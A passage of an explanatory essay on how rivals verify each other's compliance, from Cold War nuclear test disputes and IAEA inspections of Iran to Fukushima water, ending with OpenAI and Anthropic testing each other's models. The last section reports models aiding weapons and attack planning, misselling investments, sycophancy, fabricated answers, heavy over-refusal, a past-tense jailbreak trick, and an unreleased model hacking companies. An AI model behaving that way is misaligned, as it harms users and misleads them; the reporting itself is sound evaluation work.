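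Some of the accusers thought the correction was politically motivated. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that Carter's officials had introduced it to avoid confronting the Soviets, since it made tests that had looked like 300 kilotons legal. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) argued the opposite, that Washington had made false accusations because it failed to allow properly for the geology. A layperson could see that each camp had a political reason for its view, since one distrusted arms control and the other wanted more of it, but could not judge how hot the rock under Nevada was.

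American officials also misdescribed the uncertainty. Their estimates were accurate to within a "factor of two", which means that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300. That was possible, but a 300-kiloton test has less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below. If the errors were random, two such tests would have about one chance in 1,600 of both looking legal.

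Averaging several independent kinds of seismic measurement reduces random error. A random error of a factor of 2 falls to 1.6 with two methods and to 1.5 with three. But averaging does not reduce a systematic error, such as the one that would result if every method were calibrated to the wrong rock. The joint failure probability has the same problem.

By 1987 the evidence that the Soviets were complying was fairly good. About 10 of their more than 200 tests had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, but the same methods put about as many American tests over it, as measurement error should when both countries test close to the limit. Lawrence Livermore, one of the American laboratories that designed nuclear weapons, told the Senate in open testimony that February that the pattern was consistent with compliance. The laboratory had no obvious reason to clear the Soviets, so for a layperson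 its testimony was probably the most useful single statement in the dispute. In June 1988 the director of the US arms control agency nevertheless repeated the charge that the Soviets had likely violated the limit. Asked to justify it, he said that Washington called violations likely because it could not yet verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt.

Measurements inside the Soviet Union could have settled the matter, and a private group, the NRDC, was the first to arrange them. In May 1986 it agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place three seismic stations around the Semipalatinsk site. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported in July that American scientists had installed the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet test site. The Soviet Union had suspended its tests at the time, so the stations had no Soviet nuclear explosions to measure, but they showed how well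 the local rock carried seismic waves. One station recorded a 0.01-kiloton chemical explosion from 255 kilometres away. In September 1987 the two teams set off three large chemical explosions to calibrate the instruments.

The White House rejected a proposal from members of Congress for twelve official stations of this kind, while complaining that seismologists lacked hard data from Soviet territory. It preferred a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable down a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which it shortens shows the size of the explosion. CORRTEX needs the testing state's cooperation, so it is useless against a secret test. Van der Vink and Paine argue that this appealed to officials who opposed a complete ban, because work on CORRTEX took time away from finding ways to police one. They also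 speculate that the Soviet weapons establishment liked CORRTEX for the same reason. If so, the rivals shared an interest in continuing to test, which newspaper readers could not have inferred from their public hostility.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each government let the other's scientists measure one explosion at its test site. CORRTEX readings of the American test in Nevada were about 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. The State Department said the test complied with the treaty, and an American ambassador said the Soviets had no problem with it either. The test probably did comply, because CORRTEX had a margin of error of about 30%. The Soviet news agency TASS pointed out that distant Soviet seismometers, the kind of instrument Washington dismissed as unreliable, had measured 140 kilotons. For the Soviet test of 14 September, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in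 *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, combined two kinds of seismic measurement and obtained 113 kilotons, well inside the limit.

In February 1990 the US government stopped calling the violations likely and reported only that "past evidence suggested" that some tests had exceeded the threshold. That September the Senate unanimously approved the treaty, with new verification rules. *Советско-американский проект*, a Russian history by Амрамина and Пилипенко, credits the NRDC's project with getting the stalled talks moving. The project may have helped, but relations between the two governments were also improving fast, so its effect is hard to isolate.

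The dispute shows that an opponent's likelihood of reporting a suspected violation can depend on what it wants from the treaty. The Carter administration, which wanted a complete test ban, saw the high readings and complained in private. Its successors, who did not want one, publicly accused the Soviets of cheating, based on much the same data. So a layperson could not have taken public silence in the late 1970s as agreement that the Soviets were complying, or the accusations of the 1980s as good evidence that they were cheating.

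### Missiles destroyed and missiles disputed

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was simpler to verify because it banned a whole class of weapons, ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Finding one forbidden missile was enough to show a violation, so inspectors did not need precise measurements or counts. By June 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American, while inspectors from the other side watched. Each side could also make short-notice visits to declared sites, up to twenty a year at first and ten a year by the end. Inspectors lived beside missile factories in Votkinsk, Russia, and in Utah, and monitored what left the gates. Inspections ended in 2001.

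Each government had good grounds for agreeing that the other had destroyed its declared missiles, but their agreement on this did not cover missiles outside the declarations. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had Soviet-made SS-23 missiles, a type the INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to eliminate. Moscow said it had handed them over before the treaty was signed, but Washington suspected bad faith.

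The larger dispute began after the inspections ended. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied that the missile's range was illegal and made its own accusations, including that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. In January 2019 Russia displayed a launch canister for the 9M729, but looking at a canister does not show how far the missile can fly. The United States left the treaty that August.

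The NATO allies had backed the American charge, which gave laypeople several endorsements, but all from one side. Much of the evidence was secret, so outsiders could not tell how many allies had checked it for themselves. The two opponents never agreed on the facts. People who had trusted the treaty because both sides once vouched for it now had only two accusations, and no inspectors' reports to help decide between them.

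### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build new early-warning radars only on the edge of their territory, facing outwards, because a radar deep inland might help to guide a defence against missiles. In 1983 American satellites spotted a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border. The United States called it a breach, but the Soviet Union maintained for years that it was for tracking objects in space. In 1987 the Soviet government let American congressmen visit the unfinished site. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his parliament that the radar violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union later dismantled it.

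Such an admission is very strong evidence of a breach. Suppose a guilty government would confess one time in twenty, and an innocent one, one time in a thousand. A confession is then 50 times as likely from a guilty government. The evidence in the real case was a little weaker, because Mikhail Gorbachev's government could blame its predecessors and wanted better relations with the West. But it had little apparent reason to confess to a breach that had not happened.

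The case also shows that an accuser's record on one charge is a poor guide to whether it is right about another. In the same reports of the 1980s, the United States accused Moscow correctly over the Krasnoyarsk radar and almost certainly wrongly over the size of its nuclear tests. Laypeople would have misjudged one of these charges if they had either believed everything Washington said about Soviet cheating or dismissed it all as propaganda. They might have done better by asking what kind of evidence each charge needed. Judging the radar took a map, a photograph and an argument about its purpose, whereas the charge about the tests depended on a disputed correction for rock that nobody can see.

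### The end of inspections

The New START treaty, signed in 2010 and extended in 2021, combined the three kinds of evidence. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 delivery vehicles and provided for on-site verification, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, which draws on the Russian broadcaster RT. The two sides exchanged detailed data, and inspectors could choose a missile at the other side's base and count its warheads. Satellites can photograph a silo but can't show how many warheads are on the missile inside.

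Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia barred American inspectors from its sites in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the United States then withheld its own data. Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits, but from then on the United States had to check this mainly with satellites and other intelligence. Any public agreement that Russia was complying would therefore have been much weaker evidence than in 2019.

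New START expired on 5 February 2026. Two days later, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By contrast, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* says that after the expiry there were no formal treaties limiting the US and Russian arsenals, no tacit understandings and no talks. A few Cold War agreements survive, such as a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war, but they do not limit weapons. Russia offered to keep the old limits for a time, but the United States declined because it wanted a new agreement that included China. Six months after the expiry, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in further initiatives.

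Nothing has yet replaced the inspections, though VietNamNet reports that on 19 October 2026 Donald Trump said he was willing to discuss nuclear disarmament with Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping at a summit in China the following month, and that the Kremlin called for talks to restart urgently. Verification between enemies lasts only as long as both sides want it, and either side can end it without having been caught doing anything wrong.

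### Who was the evidence for?

Each government checked the other mostly for its own purposes, to decide whether it could safely limit its weapons, and it could act on secret evidence that it never showed to anyone else. In the United States, the Senate also had to be convinced, because a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of its members. Few senators were seismologists, so they were in some ways laypeople too, but they had expert staff and access to classified information. Before the 1990 vote on the testing treaties, the Senate Intelligence Committee produced a classified report of more than 100 pages and published only its key findings.

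The public learned the result second-hand, by seeing the Senate approve the treaty unanimously, with the votes of senators who had disagreed about arms control for years. The vote was some evidence that the verification rules were sound, because opponents of the treaty would have used a serious flaw in them if they had known of one. But the vote was also a judgement about American interests, and a senator might vote for a treaty despite doubting that anyone could verify it.

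Sometimes the two governments shared information that the public was not allowed to see. As part of ratification, the Soviet Union gave the United States the yields of five past tests. Publishing them would have let independent seismologists check the disputed formula. According to van der Vink and Paine, Moscow was willing to have the figures published, but Washington refused. The NRDC and a lawyers' group sued for their release, and the court dismissed the case after the Soviet Union dissolved.

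The NRDC's stations came closest to providing evidence for outsiders, because the university scientists who ran them did not work for either government's weapons programme. American universities then built a larger network, which was to have about 20 stations across the former Soviet Union by 1993. A comparable number in the United States sent data to Russia. Seismologists outside government could analyse the data from these stations. Most laypeople could not have read a seismogram, but they could have noticed whether independent scientists in both countries reached the same conclusion, and whether either government objected.

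## How do international inspectors win acceptance from hostile states?

Under the Cold War treaties, each government did most of the checking on its enemy itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks on behalf of all its members and gives them all the same answer. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and accept safeguards, the Agency's measures for checking that nuclear material does not go into weapons. By June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to Rafael Grossi in the *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*. Many of these states distrust each other, and a government under suspicion can easily believe that the inspectors work for its enemies.

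### From suspicion to verdict

The process starts with a state declaring all its nuclear material. For each plant, inspectors add what arrived to the opening stock, subtract what left, and compare the result with what is there now. Measurement is never exact, so small differences are normal, but large or repeated ones need an explanation.

Inspectors can't measure everything, so they pick items at random. The Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need, as roughly enough for one weapon when it is in highly enriched uranium. Suppose a store holds 100 canisters, each with 5 kilograms of uranium-235, and a state empties five of them to get enough for a bomb. If inspectors measure 37 canisters at random, they have a 91% chance of picking at least one of the five. A state could instead take a little from every canister, so inspectors also need to make some very exact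 measurements. Few other verifiers can calculate their detection probability like this, but the calculation covers only the canisters that the state has declared.

Between visits, the Agency relies on seals and cameras. If nobody has broken the seal on a container, inspectors don't have to measure its contents again. They call this "continuity of knowledge", and if they lose it, they have to start again from the state's declarations.

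Inspectors also wipe cloths over walls and machinery to collect the microscopic particles that nuclear work sheds. These particles are hard to clean away, and a laboratory can tell from a few of them how far the uranium was enriched. The Agency sends the samples out under code numbers, normally to more than one laboratory, and its network includes laboratories in the United States, Russia, France and Japan. An analyst who wanted to frame a country would have to guess which sample came from it, and would normally also need another laboratory to report the same false result.

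The inspectors come from many countries, and a state may turn down individuals. The power to refuse makes inspections easier to accept, since no government has to admit an enemy's citizens, but a state can also use it to get rid of inspectors who know its plants well. Iran has rejected some inspectors and defended this as a sovereign right in a note that the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

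Member states also bring the Agency their suspicions, along with material such as satellite photographs and stolen documents. The Agency's staff weigh these against their own findings, and the director general reports to the Board of Governors. The Board has 35 member countries, including France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States (UN News, 2025). It can find that a state has broken its agreement and report that state to the UN Security Council. Because a majority vote is enough, a layperson has to check who voted for a finding to see whether opposed states agreed on it.

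Laypeople can usually find out how countries voted, because diplomats tell journalists. They can also learn how the system works, what the director general said and how the accused state replied. They cannot see the camera images, the laboratory results or the intelligence, and even the reports on Iran are restricted to official use until the Board releases them. Some of this secrecy is probably necessary, because states would not open their plants if the Agency published everything it saw there. Laypeople therefore rely on rival governments, which see more of the evidence than they do but not all of it, to complain if the staff have misused it.

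### Iraq before 1991

Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections at its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Inspectors came about twice a year, counted the reactor fuel and found it where Iraq said it was. The Agency reported no diversion throughout the 1980s.

Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium in secret, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The inspectors did not go into those buildings because Iraq had declared no nuclear material there. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. In June 1991 a team photographed trucks carrying away parts of calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that separate uranium isotopes, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme soon afterwards. It later emerged that after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had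 also planned to take the safeguarded reactor fuel for a bomb.

The Agency's statements about the declared fuel had been true. They did not cover the other buildings, and more inspectors or better scales would not have helped, because every inspector worked from the same list. In the terms used earlier, the joint failure probability was close to 1 for anything that Iraq left off the list. Iraq's enemies had not found the calutrons either, although they had satellites and spies and every reason to look. (In 2002 and 2003, intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake about Iraq.)

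The Agency's members then changed the rules. In the early 1990s the Board confirmed that inspectors could ask to visit undeclared places, and it began asking states to report a new plant as soon as they decided to build one, a rule known as modified Code 3.1. Swipe sampling became routine later in the decade. In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, which requires a state to declare much more, including its uranium mines and its manufacture of enrichment equipment, and to let inspectors into undeclared locations at short notice.

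Signing the protocol is voluntary. By Grossi's count, 144 states had one in force in June 2025. For a state with a protocol, the Agency may eventually conclude that all its nuclear material is in peaceful use. For a state without one, it can normally conclude this only about the material the state has declared. The two conclusions look much the same in a newspaper headline, but the weaker one is roughly what the Agency could have said about Iraq in 1989, when Iraq had a secret nuclear weapons program.

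### Two rivals that inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil have gone further than most rivals in accepting inspection. In the 1970s and early 1980s both had military governments and enrichment projects outside international safeguards, and each suspected that the other wanted a bomb. After civilian governments took over, their presidents began visiting each other's nuclear sites. In 1991 the two countries set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro. Inspectors from each country examine the other's plants. Most of them keep their ordinary jobs in their own countries' nuclear organisations and join ABACC for particular missions.

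Under this arrangement, the inspectors understand the technology and have a reason to care, since an Argentine who overlooks a Brazilian bomb programme puts his own country at risk. Each side also has a reason not to make absurd demands, because the other side inspects it in turn. A layperson can follow this reasoning without knowing any physics.

But the rivalry between Brazil and Argentina has faded. Both countries want to protect their enrichment technology and limit what outsiders can demand, and for many years both declined to sign the Additional Protocol. In 2004 Brazil used screens to keep IAEA inspectors from fully seeing the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, saying it was protecting commercial secrets. Argentina had no strong reason to side with the inspectors. On such questions the two governments resemble the experts with the same bias in Krishna and Morgan's model,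 and hearing from both adds little to hearing from one.

Under a December 1991 agreement among Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA, IAEA inspectors also check the nuclear material, and the IAEA draws its own conclusions. A layperson in Chile, for example, should probably give more weight to the neighbours' agreement because the IAEA, which does not share their interests, has checked it. The mutual inspections seem to have helped most at the start, when the two governments still had serious doubts about each other.

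### Iran under the 2015 deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The IAEA had to verify the limits. In 2018 its director general, Yukiya Amano, told the Board that Iran was keeping its commitments and that inspectors had reached every site they needed to visit. According to the IAEA, its inspectors were spending 3,000 days a year in Iran, had fitted about 2,000 tamper-proof seals, and were collecting hundreds of thousands of camera images a day, about half of all such images worldwide. World Nuclear News' *IAEA confirms Iranian cooperation* reported that they had also used the Additional Protocol's short-notice visits more than 60 times.

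Donald Trump had campaigned against the Iran nuclear deal, but his administration twice certified to Congress in 2017 that Iran was complying. Press TV (2017), Iran's state broadcaster, reported that he refused to do so again that October. He mainly argued that the United States had given up too much for what it got, while his officials mostly accepted that Iran was within the technical limits. The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018. The earlier certifications are still good evidence that Iran was keeping to the limits, because the administration would have liked to find a breach.

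Amano had qualified his verdict. The Agency was still evaluating whether Iran had undeclared nuclear material, so "Iran is complying" did not mean "Iran is hiding nothing." In 2019 and 2020, inspectors visited three undeclared locations, Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan, and found man-made uranium particles at each. They could visit these sites because Iran was then applying the Additional Protocol, as the deal required. Iran stopped applying both the protocol and modified Code 3.1 in February 2021.

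By 2025 the Agency had concluded that the three sites belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that Iran had run until the early 2000s. Grossi told the Board that Iran had given no technically credible explanation for the particles and had cleaned up the sites in ways that hampered the inspectors. This does not contradict what Amano reported in 2018, because he was describing limits that Iran accepted in 2015, while Grossi was mostly describing what had happened in other places more than a decade before.

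### The Board's finding and Iran's answer

On 12 June 2025 the Board adopted a resolution that the United States, Britain, France and Germany had drafted. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) reports 19 votes in favour, three against (China, Russia and Burkina Faso) and 11 abstentions. In the text, which the Agency published as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate over the undeclared sites since 2019 breached its safeguards agreement. It also found that the Agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. It did not find that Iran had diverted any, or that it was building a bomb.

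Iran had already replied to the report behind the resolution. In the note that the IAEA circulated, Iran accused Grossi of bias and complained that his main assessments depended on documents from Israel, which it called a staunch enemy and blamed for assassinating Iranian nuclear scientists. It also pointed out that the Board had closed its inquiry into Iran's past nuclear work in December 2015. After the vote, Iran called the resolution political and announced a new enrichment plant, according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025).

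The complaint about Israel is partly fair, because Israel wants evidence against Iran and so has a motive to forge it. But an enemy's tip can be useful even if nobody trusts the enemy, provided that a neutral party can test it. Here the Agency's own inspectors took the samples, and Iran did not deny that the particles were there. Iran blamed sabotage, and some five years after the visits it said its security services had recently found new clues. A saboteur could in principle have contaminated a site, but Iran had not convinced the Agency that this had happened.

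The Agency's account of a whole structured programme is harder for an outsider to judge, because it probably relies more on documents and photographs whose origin Iran disputes. A layperson can reasonably trust the particle evidence more than the history the Agency built around it, and can see the difference by noticing which parts of the report Iran contests.

A layperson can learn less from the votes of China and Russia. Both had signed the 2015 nuclear deal, but they are also Iran's allies. A government may vote against a resolution either because it doubts the facts or because it thinks condemning Iran will make things worse.

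### After the strikes

Israel attacked Iran the day after the vote, and on 22 June the United States struck three nuclear sites. The Agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for new inspections, but Iran cancelled that agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. The IAEA's June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, describes these events.

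The greatest worry is a stock of uranium enriched to 60%, which is a short technical step from the 90% needed for weapons. The Agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of it on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of that, and the Agency worked out the rest from the plants' past operating records. Enriched further, the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Nobody outside Iran can now confirm where it is. Commercial satellite pictures showed regular traffic around the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had kept such material, but they can't show what the vehicles were carrying.

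In peacetime, an outsider could fairly infer from Iran's refusal to admit inspectors that it was hiding something. The refusal is much weaker evidence now that Iran's nuclear sites have been bombed. Suppose that in peacetime a state hiding material would refuse access 60% of the time and an innocent state 10% of the time. A refusal is then six times as likely from the guilty state. After its nuclear sites are bombed, a state might refuse 95% of the time if guilty and 80% if innocent, a ratio of only about 1.2. These figures are invented, but the strikes clearly gave an innocent Iran new reasons to refuse. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly calls the inability to verify a deficiency of control and not evidence of diversion.

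Two details count against Iran. The Agency says the June 2025 strikes left 13 declared facilities untouched, but in the months before the June 2026 report inspectors got into only the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Damage can't explain this lack of access, although war might. Iran has also never told the Agency the location of the new enrichment plant it declared in June 2025, even though the Agency offered to examine the plans in an office in Tehran.

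Inspectors have still not regained the access they lost. In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi said inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). The fighting flared up again, and on 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Associated Press' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) puts the vote at 23 to 3, with China, Russia and Niger against. Iran's ambassador said Iran had not suspended its safeguards obligations but could not carry them out under military attack. In November Grossi told the Board that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). By the end of the month, Iran's nuclear chief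 said the Agency could not demand access unless it condemned the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reported that an Iranian deputy foreign minister said the Agency probably wanted to inspect the bombed sites to measure how well American weapons had worked. There is no public evidence of this. But whatever Iran's motives, a thorough inspection would show what survived, and the United States sits on the Board that receives the results. States accept inspectors partly because they expect that showing their innocence will make them safer. A government that thinks the reports will help an enemy choose its next targets has much less reason to let inspectors in.

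### Treated water from Fukushima

The wrecked reactors at Fukushima in Japan have produced large amounts of contaminated water. The plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), filters it with a system called ALPS, which removes most radioactive substances but not tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. TEPCO then dilutes the water and pumps it into the sea. A release that began in October 2026 was to include about 7,800 tonnes of water containing 1.4 trillion becquerels of tritium, according to Xinhua's *Japan begins 25th release of Fukushima nuclear-contaminated wastewater into ocean* (2026). That is about 180,000 becquerels per litre, so TEPCO has to dilute the water about 120-fold to meet its limit of 1,500 becquerels per litre.

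Before the releases began, Japan asked the IAEA to review the plan. In 2021 the IAEA set up a task force made up of Agency staff and eleven outside experts, including one each from China, Russia and South Korea. In July 2023 the IAEA concluded that the plan met international safety standards and that the effect on people and the environment would be negligible. It also said that it was neither recommending nor endorsing Japan's decision.

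Much of the evidence came from comparisons between laboratories. Technicians divide one well-mixed batch of water among several laboratories, and each measures its portion separately and reports a value with its uncertainty. Suppose one finds 150 becquerels per litre with an uncertainty of 6, and another finds 160 with an uncertainty of 8. The combined uncertainty is √(6² + 8²) = 10, so ordinary error would explain the gap of 10. A gap of 40 would mean that at least one of them had made a mistake. The first comparison included the Agency's own laboratories and others in France, South Korea, Switzerland and the United States, and the results supported TEPCO's figures.

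This procedure is good at exposing a company that misreports its measurements. It can't show whether the sample was typical of the water in the other tanks, or whether the filters will still work in twenty years. China raised both objections and added that Japan had asked the Agency to assess only the option Japan had already chosen. The Chinese member of the task force, Liu Senlin, complained in the Chinese press that the report was hasty and that the Agency had treated the experts' views only as advice. So an expert from a hostile state can serve on a panel without agreeing with its report.

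China banned all Japanese seafood when the first release started on 24 August 2023. Japan's exports of marine products to China fell from ¥87.1 billion in 2022 to ¥6.1 billion in 2024, according to *Japan's Marine Product Exports in 2024*. The remaining exports were goods such as pearls and ornamental carp.

In September 2024 Japan and China agreed that China would take part in wider monitoring under the IAEA and could have samples for its own analysis, which answered the complaint about sampling. Grossi reported that in April 2025 experts from China, South Korea, Russia and Switzerland joined IAEA staff in collecting treated water that TEPCO had already diluted. At the end of June, China's customs administration reopened the market to seafood from all of Japan except Tokyo, Fukushima and eight other prefectures. TRT World's *China partially lifts ban on seafood imports from Japan* reported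 the administration's reason, that long-term international monitoring and China's own sampling had found nothing abnormal.

China made that statement against its own interest, and it was probably the most useful endorsement in the affair for a layperson. China had spent two years telling the world the water was dangerous, had taken its own samples, and would have gained much from a bad result. Beijing may have been looking for a reason to relax the ban, since relations with Tokyo were improving, but it could have cited only Japan's promises about food inspection, which it also mentioned, without vouching for the water.

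China stopped the imports again in November 2025, after Japan's new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, angered Beijing with remarks about a possible conflict over Taiwan. Jiji Press' *15 years on* reported no new finding about radioactivity. A layperson who judged the water's safety by the import rules would have concluded that it was dangerous in 2023, mostly safe in the summer of 2025 and dangerous again by winter, although the measurements had hardly changed.

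Some opponents object for reasons other than the measurements. Xinhua's *Opposition remains on 3rd anniversary of Japan's ocean discharge of nuclear wastewater* (2026) reported that Japan's national fisheries federation still opposes the releases because, it says, TEPCO began them without the understanding of fishermen and the public, and the lost markets have not fully recovered. These objections aren't doubts about the laboratory results, so more results won't satisfy them.

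Chinese officials kept working with the inspectors during the import halt. In February 2026, representatives of China and Russia helped choose seafood for testing at a port in Fukushima prefecture, according to AiSeek's *IAEA Publishes Additional Monitoring Results for ALPS-Treated Water in February 2026* (2026), an automated summary of the IAEA's report. The summary also reports that the laboratories' results agreed with the conclusions of July 2023. China's state news agency still calls the water "nuclear-contaminated".

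## Have rival AI developers and critics endorsed each other's safety claims?

The AI industry has no inspection body like the IAEA, but in a few cases a rival company or an outside critic has examined a developer's models or arguments and published the result. Nearly all of these checks required the developer's consent. The main exception is the lawsuit that California brought against OpenAI in November 2026, which could give an opponent evidence that the company did not choose to share.

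### Two rivals test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. They compete for the same customers, so each stood to gain if the other's models looked dangerous. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini), and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models have since replaced all six, so the results are useful mainly as a first trial of cross-evaluation.

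Anthropic and OpenAI each tested the other's models through its public API, which outside programmers use to send requests to a model. This gave them roughly the access any paying customer has, except that each company relaxed some of the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Testers could therefore see how the model itself behaved, but not whether the finished product would have stopped a harmful answer. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) explains that Anthropic also had to leave out any test that depends on reading a model's private reasoning.

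Anthropic automated most of its testing. A version of Claude played a user, or invented a workplace with files and colleagues, and tried to get the tested model to behave badly over a long conversation. Claude then scored the transcripts, usually without any sign of which model had produced them, and researchers read some of them.

In these simulations, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped users shop for nuclear materials, make drugs and bombs, and plan attacks on sporting events, and a plain request was usually enough. GPT-4.1 also agreed to move a 68-year-old retired widow, who had worried about volatility, into risky investments that would earn her adviser higher fees. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things, though it resisted more. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The worst cases, in which a model encouraged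 a user who seemed delusional, were most common in Opus 4 and GPT-4.1.

In turn, OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it. They were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting forbidden answers out of a model. One simple trick was to ask in the past tense how people used to do the harmful thing. On tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time and were often wrong when they did answer, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers.

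For a layperson, the most useful results are those a company had a commercial reason to leave out. Anthropic concluded that o3 was as well behaved as its own best models or better. An automatic grader used by OpenAI scored the Claude models below o3 and o4-mini on one jailbreak test, but OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the errors and decided that most of the gap arose because the grader had often marked tactful refusals as failures. OpenAI could have embarrassed its rival by publishing only the raw scores. These disclosures suggest that both companies were fairly honest, at least about what they found.

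Summaries can leave out important findings, though. Anthropic's opening summary gives o4-mini the same praise as o3, but the detailed results describe o4-mini as worse than the Claude models in many respects, including cooperation with misuse. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*, described the results as mixed, which was about right.

The tests could have missed rare misbehaviour. Each model's misuse score was an average over about 1,250 conversations. If a model misbehaved at random in one conversation in 1,000, there would be a 71% chance of seeing it at least once. At one in 10,000 the chance would be only 12%, and the public has far more than 10,000 conversations a day with a popular model. The real chances of detection were probably better because the tester was trying to elicit misbehaviour, but nobody can calculate them. IAEA inspectors can calculate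 theirs because they know how many canisters are in the store.

Unfamiliarity also lowered the chance of detecting problems. Anthropic ran OpenAI's models in a set-up built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors using software tools in about 6% of transcripts. Bowman and colleagues say this makes the most complicated tests, such as those for deception, harder to interpret.

Neither company declared the other's models safe. Anthropic's broadest statement was that no model it tested, from either company, was "egregiously misaligned", and that it was not acutely worried about sabotage or loss of control. Part of its reason was that the models had been in public use for some time, which was already public knowledge. OpenAI said that Anthropic's tests had mostly found weaknesses OpenAI was already working on.

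Anthropic expected exercises like this to remain a small part of its testing because they take so much organising, and it thought publishing its test materials would have a wider effect. This fits the earlier point that commercial rivals have little reason to fund such a search.

### The pact that nobody announced

The two companies later discussed a contract requiring such tests, as The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported on 21 September 2026. According to the South Korean broadcaster SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, the companies' lawyers had worked on a legally binding agreement earlier in the year. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercially available models and would have kept none of the other's data.

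There is no evidence that either company signed the deal. A source told The Information that it was unclear whether they had finished it before an unreleased OpenAI model hacked other companies in July, and both companies declined to comment. Rai (2026) described the talks as ongoing in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*. Two days later, Ehsan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons, but this is weak evidence because his source was a podcast's summary of the coverage.

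AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* reports that the proposed pact excluded unreleased models, so it would not have covered the July hacking even if it had been signed. Elon Musk, whose company also builds AI models, suggested at a conference on 15 September that rivals should review each other's models before release, which would fill that gap.

Ehsan gives plausible reasons why companies hesitate to let rivals test their models. A tester learns where its rival's model breaks, and could use the answers it collects to train a cheaper imitation. A written warning from a rival would also help anyone who later sued. Musk said the liability would be "enormous" for a company that released a model after such a warning. Fear of liability would push a company to fix the flaws its rival found, but it also gives the company a reason to refuse testing. A law requiring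 every developer to allow testing by rivals would remove the option to refuse.

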